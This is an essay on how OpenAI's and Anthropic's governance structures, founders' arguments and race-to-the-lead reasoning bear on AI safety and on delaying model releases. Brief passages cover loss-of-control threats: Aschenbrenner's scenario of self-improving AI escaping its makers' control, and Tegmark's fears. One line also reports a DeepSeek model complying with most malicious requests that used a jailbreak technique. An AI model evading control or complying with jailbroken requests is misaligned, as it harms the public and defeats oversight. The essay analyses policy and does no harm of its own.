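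The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Jennings obtained. As before, the non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than in an ordinary public benefit corporation, where directors balance the two.

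The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In 2023, the directors had few options short of dismissing the chief executive, and the dismissal split the company. Delaying one product gives employees much less reason to revolt. The committee had this authority before the restructuring, but OpenAI must now notify the attorneys general before materially changing it. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

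Bonta's terms help officials watch for mission drift. The non-profit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI also committed to publish its Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The stop-and-assist clause, previously a voluntary promise, therefore appears in a document that two state officials relied on, although its trigger is as loosely defined as before.

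The same terms have weaknesses. The non-profit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, called Class N, and its board may give them up. The deal requires only two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and it allowed a year to arrange this. The others may sit on both boards and so oversee their own decisions.

The non-profit also has a financial interest. Its stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would shrink its endowment. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal in 2023 was its most forceful attempt to use that control, and the business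 reversed it within five days.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to protect its mission without putting a charity in control. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they own a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect some of its directors. In 2023, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they could elect one of five directors, a number due to rise in stages to three. By October 2026 they could elect four of seven.

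The trust's right to fill a majority of board seats does not guarantee it a majority of sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant on 7 October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by stockholders, among them Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. In a tie, the chief executive had the casting vote.

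The trustees' power over the chief executive is also indirect. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, they cannot dismiss Amodei but can elect directors who would. They generally have no vote on other stockholder matters, where a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who oversees it.

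Outsiders cannot judge exactly how secure the trust is, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who explained the trust in 2023 called this a "failsafe" for stockholders. It is the most important provision for anyone relying on the trust to resist stockholders. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the trust, so the mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trustees can also block major decisions, under rules that are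 also undisclosed.

In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when that hurts stockholders in the near term. Someone who buys shares after reading this has little reason to complain if a model comes out late. But OpenAI's investors had read a blunter warning and still wanted Altman back. Anthropic may face more pressure, since The Irish Times expects it to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

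Anthropic's arrangement has one clear advantage over OpenAI's, because its trustees do not become richer when the company does. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of outside enforcement. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect or could set conditions for approving a restructuring.

### A purpose that others can cite

People without a board seat or a vote can also invoke a company's written purpose. In September 2025, after deaths that followed users' long conversations with ChatGPT, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board. According to MLex, they said that ensuring the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. In the California agreement, signed the following month, OpenAI committed to keep reducing the risks to teenagers. The officials could have pursued any chatbot maker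 under consumer-protection law, but they could treat safety as an existing obligation only because OpenAI had a charitable mission.

Reporters and former employees have used the mission in a similar way. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI released former employees from the promises. The contracts were especially awkward for a company that claims a duty to all of humanity.

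In both cases, outsiders held the company to its purpose only after the harm was known. The attorneys general had more success with the restructuring because they intervened before OpenAI completed it, and they preserved the non-profit's control. None of these cases involved delaying a model that the company wanted to release. Outsiders rarely know enough about an unreleased model to demand a delay, so they depend on staff and directors who do.

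### Why the mission has to name safety

Staff, directors and outsiders can defend only the purpose a company has given them. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a mission is any feature of a project that makes people value its success over and above their pay. Someone who joins a company to build AGI will therefore work harder at building it, and may resent a delay more than a colleague who came for the salary. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 without feeling they were betraying the mission, because they could also pursue beneficial AGI at Microsoft.

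The mission's wording matters even more in law. Delaware's condition that directors consider only the mission on safety questions is useful because the attorney general describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. If the mission were only to bring about beneficial AGI, the condition would still forbid any appeal to stockholders' interests, but it would give caution no special weight. A director could then argue that every month of delay deprives humanity of cures and wealth. A more cautious director could reply that an unsafe AGI would benefit nobody, but would have to win that argument before discussing the model itself. OpenAI has reworded its mission several times, and the short form that Altman uses refers to benefiting all of humanity but not to safety.

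Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", and when it announced a trustee's appointment, it described its mission as ensuring a "safe transition" through transformative AI. Either phrase gives a trustee grounds to ask whether a release is safe, though "responsibly" leaves much to the judgement of whoever answers. DeepSeek's stated "ultimate goal of AGI" gives no such grounds, so an engineer there who wanted to delay a model for another month of testing would have to appeal to something other than the mission.

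## The view that a mission excuses haste

A director can cite a duty to make AGI safe as a reason to delay a model, but a chief executive can cite the same duty to release it sooner, arguing that the world is safer when the company stays ahead of less careful ones. Critics who think a mission is used to excuse haste expect the chief executive to win by presenting speed as a safety measure.

It has two premises and a conclusion:

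- Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
- We are more careful than the others who would build it.
- So the safest outcome is for us to build it first.

Anyone who accepts this view has to count the dangers of going slowly. Another month of testing might catch a fault, but it also raises the chance that a reckless rival wins. A manager can therefore ask an engineer to drop a test for humanity's sake, which is harder to refuse than a request to drop it for profit. The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that a careful company stays more careful than its rivals when it hurries, and that those rivals won't speed up in response.

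### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI's founders made the argument before the company existed. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world, and promised to support all regulation. He gave no reason to think Google would be careless. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record of Musk's lawsuit.

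A month later, Altman privately proposed that the mission be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". But in the opening paragraphs they drafted for the public launch that December, Musk and Altman promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and mentioned neither Google nor being first. Both texts are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the released messages.

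OpenAI's founders soon wrote about Google's DeepMind as a rival they had to beat. In February 2016, Musk asked his colleagues for "a high sense of urgency". Days later he told Greg Brockman that OpenAI would either hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". He said a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

A plan Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman in July 2017 shows how far this thinking had shaped their priorities. To be "in the business of building safe AGI", he wrote, OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year, expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors (the chips that train AI models), grow from 55 staff to 200 by 2020, and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of the four requirements concerns safety, though the same email reported some safety research, on defending systems against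 inputs designed to fool them. Sutskever treated winning as the way to make AGI safe.

Nine days later, Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI stop being purely a non-profit at the end of the year, add a for-profit business in 2018 and eventually become a government project. The founders cited a rival as a reason to give up the legal form they had chosen to protect the mission.

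Much of this correspondence became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of stealing a charity. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit business to compete with Google. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk complained that the court "never actually ruled on the merits" and planned to appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The court had indeed not ruled on them, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise.

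The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, though the collection contains only those that came out in the lawsuit or that OpenAI chose to publish. Musk's account in court was more personal. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

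### Anthropic's bet and Amodei's warning

Anthropic gives much the same argument for working at the frontier. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it calls its position a "calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier and not cede it to developers who care less about safety.

Before launching xAI, Musk complained that OpenAI, which he left in 2018, had become a closed company working for Microsoft's profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded by people who did not trust an existing leader, and each added to the competition the others faced.

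In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on AI's possible benefits, Amodei warned against one form of this thinking. He explained that he usually wrote about the risks instead, partly to avoid grandiosity. He was often put off by public figures, including leaders of AI companies, who talked about the world after AGI as if it were "their mission to single-handedly bring it about", like a prophet leading people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world unilaterally.

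The warning deserves some weight because it comes from a chief executive whose company could profit from such talk. But Amodei objected to the grandiosity without rejecting the premises. In the same passage, he wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that essay to jar people who underestimate the dangers. A chief executive can be modest and frightened of the technology and still conclude that his company ought to develop it first.

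### Was it coming anyway?

The claim that AI is coming anyway justifies a company's haste only if it means that somebody else will build AI about as soon as the company would. If it means only that somebody will build AI eventually, the company may have time to be careful. A company that had ten years, for example, could use them for research and testing.

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI by suggesting that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. It also describes AGI as a goal so large and so vague that it takes priority over every other. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people are not set up to cooperate on climate change. This implies that companies should build data centres faster, because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.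 Like the safety argument, Schmidt's reasoning uses a future benefit to excuse a present harm.

The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), offers better evidence on timing. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, could be dangerous. Hao reports that Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should still make its next model as large as possible, as fast as possible, and then hold back its release. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. Altman sided with Amodei, and in June 2020 OpenAI began offering outsiders access to the resulting model, GPT-3.

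GPT-3 caught the attention of researchers at DeepMind, Meta and the large Chinese technology companies, but Hao concludes that nobody else put unlimited money into this approach until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If she is right, models of this kind would not have arrived without OpenAI, at least not as soon. OpenAI's founders had set out to beat Google, and their products finally led Google to speed up its own work.

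Hao's conclusion is counterfactual, and there is evidence against it. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models rely on. In his 2017 plan, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600. Google would probably have built a large language model within a few years. But those years would have been useful for safety research, and acting on the argument for haste meant giving them up.

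### Three developers who all mean well

Even if AI is coming soon, the mission excuses a company's haste only if the company is right that it is the careful one. A small example with invented risk figures shows what can happen when several companies believe this about themselves.

Developers A, B and C are equally likely to be first to AGI. Each puts the chance that its own AI would cause a catastrophe at 5%, and the chance that a rival's would at 20%. If nobody hurries, A can work out the total risk by weighting each possible winner by its chance of winning:

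(1/3 × 5%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 15%

Now suppose that haste adds 5 percentage points to a developer's own risk, because it skips some tests, and lifts its chance of being first from one third to two thirds. If A alone hurries, A calculates:

(2/3 × 10%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 13.3%

A has doubled the danger of its own product and believes that it has made the world safer. But B and C can do the same sum about themselves. When all three hurry, nobody gains any ground, and each is left with a one-third chance of winning, an own risk of 10% and rivals at 25%:

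(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 25%) = 20%

Each developer now sees more danger than if nobody had hurried. Working out whether A should go slowly when the others hurry requires one more assumption, which is that a developer that hurries is four times as likely to be first as one that doesn't. This gives a lone hurrier the same two-thirds chance as before.

| Who hurries | A's chance of being first | Total risk as A sees it |
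|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33% | 15% |
| A alone | 67% | 13.3% |
| B and C, but not A | 11% | 22.8% |
| All three | 33% | 20% |

Developer A thinks hurrying lowers the risk of a catastrophe, whether its rivals are slow or fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though all three developers want only to avoid a catastrophe. They make one more likely because they disagree about who is careful. Their missions have also made them hostile to one another.

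At most one of the three can be right. If A is correct that B's risk is 20%, then B is wrong to put it at 5%. With these numbers, A would see haste as lowering the total risk only if it rated its rivals more than 10 points worse than itself, which is twice the risk that haste adds. If A put its rivals at 12%, hurrying alone would raise the total from 9.7% to 10.7%. A company can therefore justify haste only if it believes that its rivals are much worse, as Musk believed about DeepMind.

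Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, some of its founders were unsure which of them could be trusted with control of AGI. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". For that reason, they objected to terms that would have given Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their own decisions.

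### Does doing good license cheating?

People can also act hastily without first reasoning that haste is justified. Psychologists use the term *moral licensing* for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. If this happens in AI companies, someone who thinks of her work as a service to humanity may feel less guilty about skipping a test.

List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested a related idea on workers who did not know they were in an experiment. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short jobs, to transcribe ten images of text from old German books. Only about one image in ten was illegible. Workers could skip an image by reporting it as unreadable and still receive full pay, and they got a tenth of the money on accepting the job. A dishonest worker could therefore lie about the images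 or take the advance and never finish.

List and Momeni randomly divided the workers into six groups, and 3,022 workers accepted the job. Four groups read that the firm was committed to giving back and was donating to UNICEF's education programmes. One of these groups also read that the donation was on behalf of the workers. Four of the six groups earned $1.20, including three of the groups that read a message.

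| Group earning $1.20 | Share of workers who cheated |
|---|---|
| No message | 20.9% |
| Firm's donation, message after accepting the job | 24.7% |
| Donation on workers' behalf, message after accepting the job | 27.1% |
| Firm's donation, message before accepting the job | 22.6% |

In the two groups that learned of the donation after accepting, 25.9% cheated, about a quarter more than in the group that read nothing. If the message had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The later journal version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* also reports a 24% increase.

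The economists thought moral licensing was the most likely explanation, because cheating was most common when the message gave workers some of the credit for the donation. But the difference between the two wordings was too small to rule out chance. They also acknowledged that workers might have expected a charitable firm to be lenient. The additional cheating was fairly mild, since the average cheater in the groups that read either wording skipped or lied about 6.6 images, compared with 7.4 among cheaters who had read nothing. The quality of the transcriptions did not change significantly.

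The workers did one short job for an employer they would probably never deal with again, and List and Momeni warned that permanent staff might respond differently. Most people at an AI company know its mission before they join, so they are more like the group that read the message first, whose cheating did not rise significantly. But that comparison is weak because about 95% of workers accepted the job with or without the message, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they choose an employer for its purpose.

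The experiment also tested a different kind of excuse from the one in OpenAI's emails. A worker who lies about an image knows it is wrong and may feel entitled to do it, whereas Sutskever thought that coming first was right. The experiment is therefore, at most, indirect evidence about haste in AI companies, and the emails are better evidence of how people can use a mission to justify it.

### When one developer really is more careful

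Defenders of the argument reply that one company may in fact be more careful than the rest. Suppose A is right about itself and its rivals. If A withdraws and nobody hurries, B or C will be first and the risk is 20%. If A stays in, the risk is 15%. A company that leaves to avoid sharing the blame has then made everyone less safe. Some rivals are worse, as the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project out of fear of Germany could fairly have said.

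OpenAI's early plans also included a restraint that a company interested only in winning would not have needed. In November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require board approval to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

The reply gives a company a better reason to take part than to hurry. If A's haste prompts B and C to hurry too, the risk rises back to 20%, the same as if A had withdrawn and nobody had hurried. If B and C were going to hurry anyway, it makes sense for A to hurry, because the risk is 20% if it does, 22.8% if it takes part slowly and 25% if it withdraws. A company that makes this argument therefore has to know how much its rivals' pace depends on its own.

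According to Hao, Google's pace depended heavily on OpenAI's, because Google did not fully commit until ChatGPT appeared. Defenders can answer that several companies now release comparable models within months of each other, so none could slow the others much by holding back alone. That is more plausible in 2026 than it was in 2020, though partly because companies acted on the argument.

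## The view that staying ahead serves safety

Some people who accept that a careful company has to compete also argue that being ahead is itself a safety measure. They say a lead gives its holder time to test and study dangerous systems before a less careful rival catches up. Some also argue that a careful company at the front can make its competitors copy its precautions. The first argument is usually about rivals in China, and the second is usually about other American companies.

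### A lead as time to spend

Amodei made the geopolitical argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better by taking the bargain than by competing. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it.

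Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would help with safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps within months. Developers might then need to stop for, say, six months to make sure they could still control the systems, or move much of their computing power from improving capabilities to safety work. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety, and he thinks it would almost certainly race on.

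Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty with China fanciful, based on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a government that cheated would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks AI is closer to the second case, since a lead of a few months might be decisive. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

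The same reasoning makes it harder to give up a lead for the sake of safety. If a few months can decide which country dominates the world, a government that is a few months ahead has a very strong reason to keep its lead.

Amodei's later proposal, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is more modest. He wrote that if companies in every democracy agreed to stop developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going. He wants democracies to deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He expects this to allow only a "slight moderation" in the pace, because democracies would still have to stay comfortably ahead.

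In the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, leadership in AI matters mainly for reasons other than safety. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, describes the plan's approach as building an ecosystem "hospitable to rapid experimentation and deployment", and expects the competition to depend largely on who innovates and spreads AI abroad fastest. The plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but as work to do during the race. If the country gains and keeps its lead by moving quickly, the lead does not provide extra time for testing.

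### Is a democratic lead safer?

Advocates of a democratic lead make one argument about power and another about carefulness. The argument about power is that dictators have always depended on people, who can refuse orders or rebel. *Situational Awareness* warns that a dictator with superintelligence could command millions of robotic police officers and soldiers that would never rebel, and so stay in power indefinitely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the same argument about surveillance and repression. Amodei acknowledges that democracies could also create tyranny at home if they went too far with the AI they need to resist autocracies.

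Anthropic cites several figures to support the argument about carefulness. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so users can remove any safeguards the developer added.

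These figures support the claim that American companies currently do more to prevent misuse. They are less relevant to the danger that concerns Aschenbrenner most during an intelligence explosion, which is that nobody can control the system. A model that refuses to help a terrorist might still be impossible to control if it became far more intelligent than its makers.

Tegmark objects that the competition to build AGI is a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, he writes, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it, so a victory by democracies would only determine where control was lost. He also expects an entente to push China into racing, and both sides into cutting corners. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues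 that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by treating AI as a matter of national defence rather than a threat to all of humanity.

Tegmark proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but they could not deploy AGI until they showed that the risk was acceptably small. Developing potentially uncontrollable AGI would also require safety guarantees. He compares this to the approval of jet engines, whose makers must quantify the failure rate. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think China would not stop, while Tegmark thinks its leaders have as much reason as anyone to fear an AI they can't control. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship more likely than a loss of control will probably favour the entente over Tegmark's proposal.

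### Is four months enough?

Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In May 2026, it estimated that the lead was "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The same month, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

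Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese AI, but the most capable ones are mostly Chinese. The table shows how much of each lead would remain after the six-month delay Aschenbrenner mentions, if the leader made no progress and the follower kept its pace.

| Lead before the delay | Where the figure comes from | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner's example of a tight race | 4 months behind |
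| 4 months | Epoch AI, general capability, May 2026 | 2 months behind |
| 6–7 months | Epoch AI, cyber capability, October 2026 | Level, or 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | Lower end of Anthropic's goal | 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" and upper end of Anthropic's goal | 18 months ahead |

On Epoch's main estimate, the United States would lose its lead if it paused for six months. Other measures differ somewhat. The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports a gap of roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1, but adds that the standard tests use simple set-ups instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice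 as large as measured by public tests. Applied to Epoch's estimate, that would make the lead nearly eight months, so the United States would still be ahead after a six-month pause, but by less than two months.

The gap also depends on whether one measures it in months or in capability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model then available scored 60. These measures all exclude unreleased models, so a public index can understate or overstate how far ahead a company's internal models are.

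The American lead looks more comfortable when measured in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage at ten to one and growing. The United States could therefore use part of its computing power for safety instead of giving up months of its lead. If American developers gave a fifth of their computing power to safety research, they would still have eight times as much as China for everything else. This is the less demanding of Aschenbrenner's two ways to use a lead, and it does not require anyone to stop development.

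But a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models. Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and copying American models. Aschenbrenner worried more about theft, since a country that stole a model could wipe out the lead without training anything. However, a follower that relies on copying would slow down if the leader stopped releasing models, so a pause might shrink the lead by less than the table suggests.

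### Would anyone spend it?

Even a large US lead over China might not help a company decide to delay a model. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which came out between February and April 2026, are within about half a point of one another, and the uncertainty in each score is several points. If Anthropic had delayed its model six months for safety, it would have lost ground to Google and OpenAI no matter how far behind China was.

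Amodei recognises this problem. He wants a common legal framework and industry standards to manage the race between companies within democracies. He accompanied the policy proposals in a June 2026 essay with draft legislation on testing frontier models. A law that made every American developer wait would let them use the national lead together. His version of the argument depends on regulation as much as on staying ahead, unlike the lobbying that cited China as a reason not to pass such a law.

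Advocates of a lead say much more about how to gain it than about how to use it. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate in written testimony in December 2025 that the United States and its allies should maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra 2025). The policies Anthropic recommends in its paper on 2028 are tighter chip controls, action against the copying of American models, and exports of American AI. In the good scenario it describes for that year, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". A country that was using its lead to be careful would expect the lead to shrink, at least for a while.

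Aschenbrenner assumes that at some point the United States will clearly have won and can be generous. Anthropic's paper makes that point harder to identify. It warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line" and describes a continuing contest for advantage, though it still calls the competition "in large part a race for compute". Without a finish line, a government could always find a reason to widen its lead before using any of it. Kennedy's government kept building missiles after it learned that the United States was ahead.

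At least one developer has used a lead for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model, which could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, from general release. It first gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems. Anthropic says that Firefox, one of the beneficiaries, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This is the company's own claim about its model, but it describes a concrete benefit. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months on cyber tasks, defenders have about that long to find the weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them too. That may be a good deal of time for repairing software, but it is much less for working out how to control a system more intelligent than its makers. Anthropic also gave up only some sales of a finished model and kept its place in developing the next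 one.

### How a careful company might set the standard

Anthropic's race to the top depends on commercial success. The company has to show that a developer can be careful and still win customers, so that its competitors have no excuse for being careless. Staff, customers and regulators then start to expect the same precautions elsewhere. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, adds that being at the frontier helps Anthropic hire researchers and makes its policy advice more credible. Amodei has told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic also sometimes follows its rivals when they do something great.

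Customers can push companies to fix faults they notice. When users complained in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them, OpenAI withdrew it within days. Customers are less likely to reward a company for testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most will never see the result. Sometimes a customer penalises restraint. In 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action in March, according to Dubach. A rival could reasonably have concluded that such limits hurt a company's business.

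Supporters of the race to the top most often cite safety frameworks as their example, because Anthropic published the first and other companies followed.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Relevant outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | Voluntary commitments to the White House that July |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 | The British government had asked companies for safety policies before its November summit |
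| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 | Governments were about to meet in Seoul |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 17 | Seoul deadline a week away |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 17 | Seoul deadline |

Critics point to the 17 months that Meta, a large developer, went without a published safety framework, which they consider slow if developers were racing. They don't deny that competition can improve safety, but they argue that it cannot make every developer adopt adequate precautions, so governments also need to set a minimum.

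The dates also make it doubtful that competition caused the later publications. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and to publish a framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all published in the first half of that month, as companies meeting a deadline would. Companies copying Anthropic to win customers would probably have published at scattered times, as each one felt the pressure. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, although its models compete with those of companies that did.

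OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are better evidence of copying, because they appeared before the Seoul promise. But both companies had already made safety commitments to the White House and answered the British government's request. Dubach points out that companies under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents without Anthropic's influence. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy, only a month after Anthropic published its own, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was imitating a competitor or had already been planning one.

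Anthropic may still have influenced the later companies through governments. The Seoul commitments included much the same measures that Anthropic and OpenAI had already put in writing, such as capability thresholds and a plan for what to do when a model crosses them. Officials can more easily demand something if a successful company already does it. But in that case, the other companies were acting on a promise to governments, not out of fear of losing sales to a safer competitor, so Anthropic's example would not influence a developer that has no wish to please any government.

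Publishing a safety framework has since become even weaker evidence of a race to the top, because the law now requires some companies to do it. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026, and the European Union's rules for the most capable models also call for one. The Californian law exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, which Amodei points out in response to the charge that it burdens start-ups. Evidence of a race to the top would now have to come from what companies do beyond the legal minimum, such as how strict their thresholds are and how long they test. Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, so a competitor that followed its example would have loosened its own too.

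### Does a careful company speed up its rivals?

A company can set an example only by building something its competitors want to match, and they may copy its product before they copy its precautions. Dubach sees a conflict in Anthropic's founding idea, because rivals have less reason to imitate the company as it takes more of their revenue. Anthropic also needs a lot of money, mostly for computing power. Its first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, and a round in February 2026 raised $30 billion.

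Google's response to ChatGPT, as Hao described it, is the clearest evidence that one company's success can make another hurry. That case concerns OpenAI, however, and nobody has shown that Anthropic made its competitors release models sooner. There are signs that Anthropic has at least alarmed people in China. It quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by comparing his country to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents the remark as a reason for Washington to act quickly, but it could equally be a reason for Beijing to do so. Critics of race talk fear that each side will hurry in response to the other, though here the trigger was a product rather than a speech.

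Developers accused of speeding up the race usually reply that AI is coming anyway. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," Amodei wrote in January 2026. This argument is strongest if rivals are already going as fast as their chips, money and staff allow. Another competitor then cannot speed them up, and may slow them a little by hiring their engineers and buying chips they wanted. Its safety practices can still influence them.

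The reply is harder to accept if Anthropic has a strong influence on its rivals. A company that can embarrass its competitors into publishing a framework, or win enough of their customers to make them change their practices, can probably also make them launch sooner. "Nearly as fast" also implies some acceleration, and people who want a lead so that they can use the time for safety work consider a few months very valuable.

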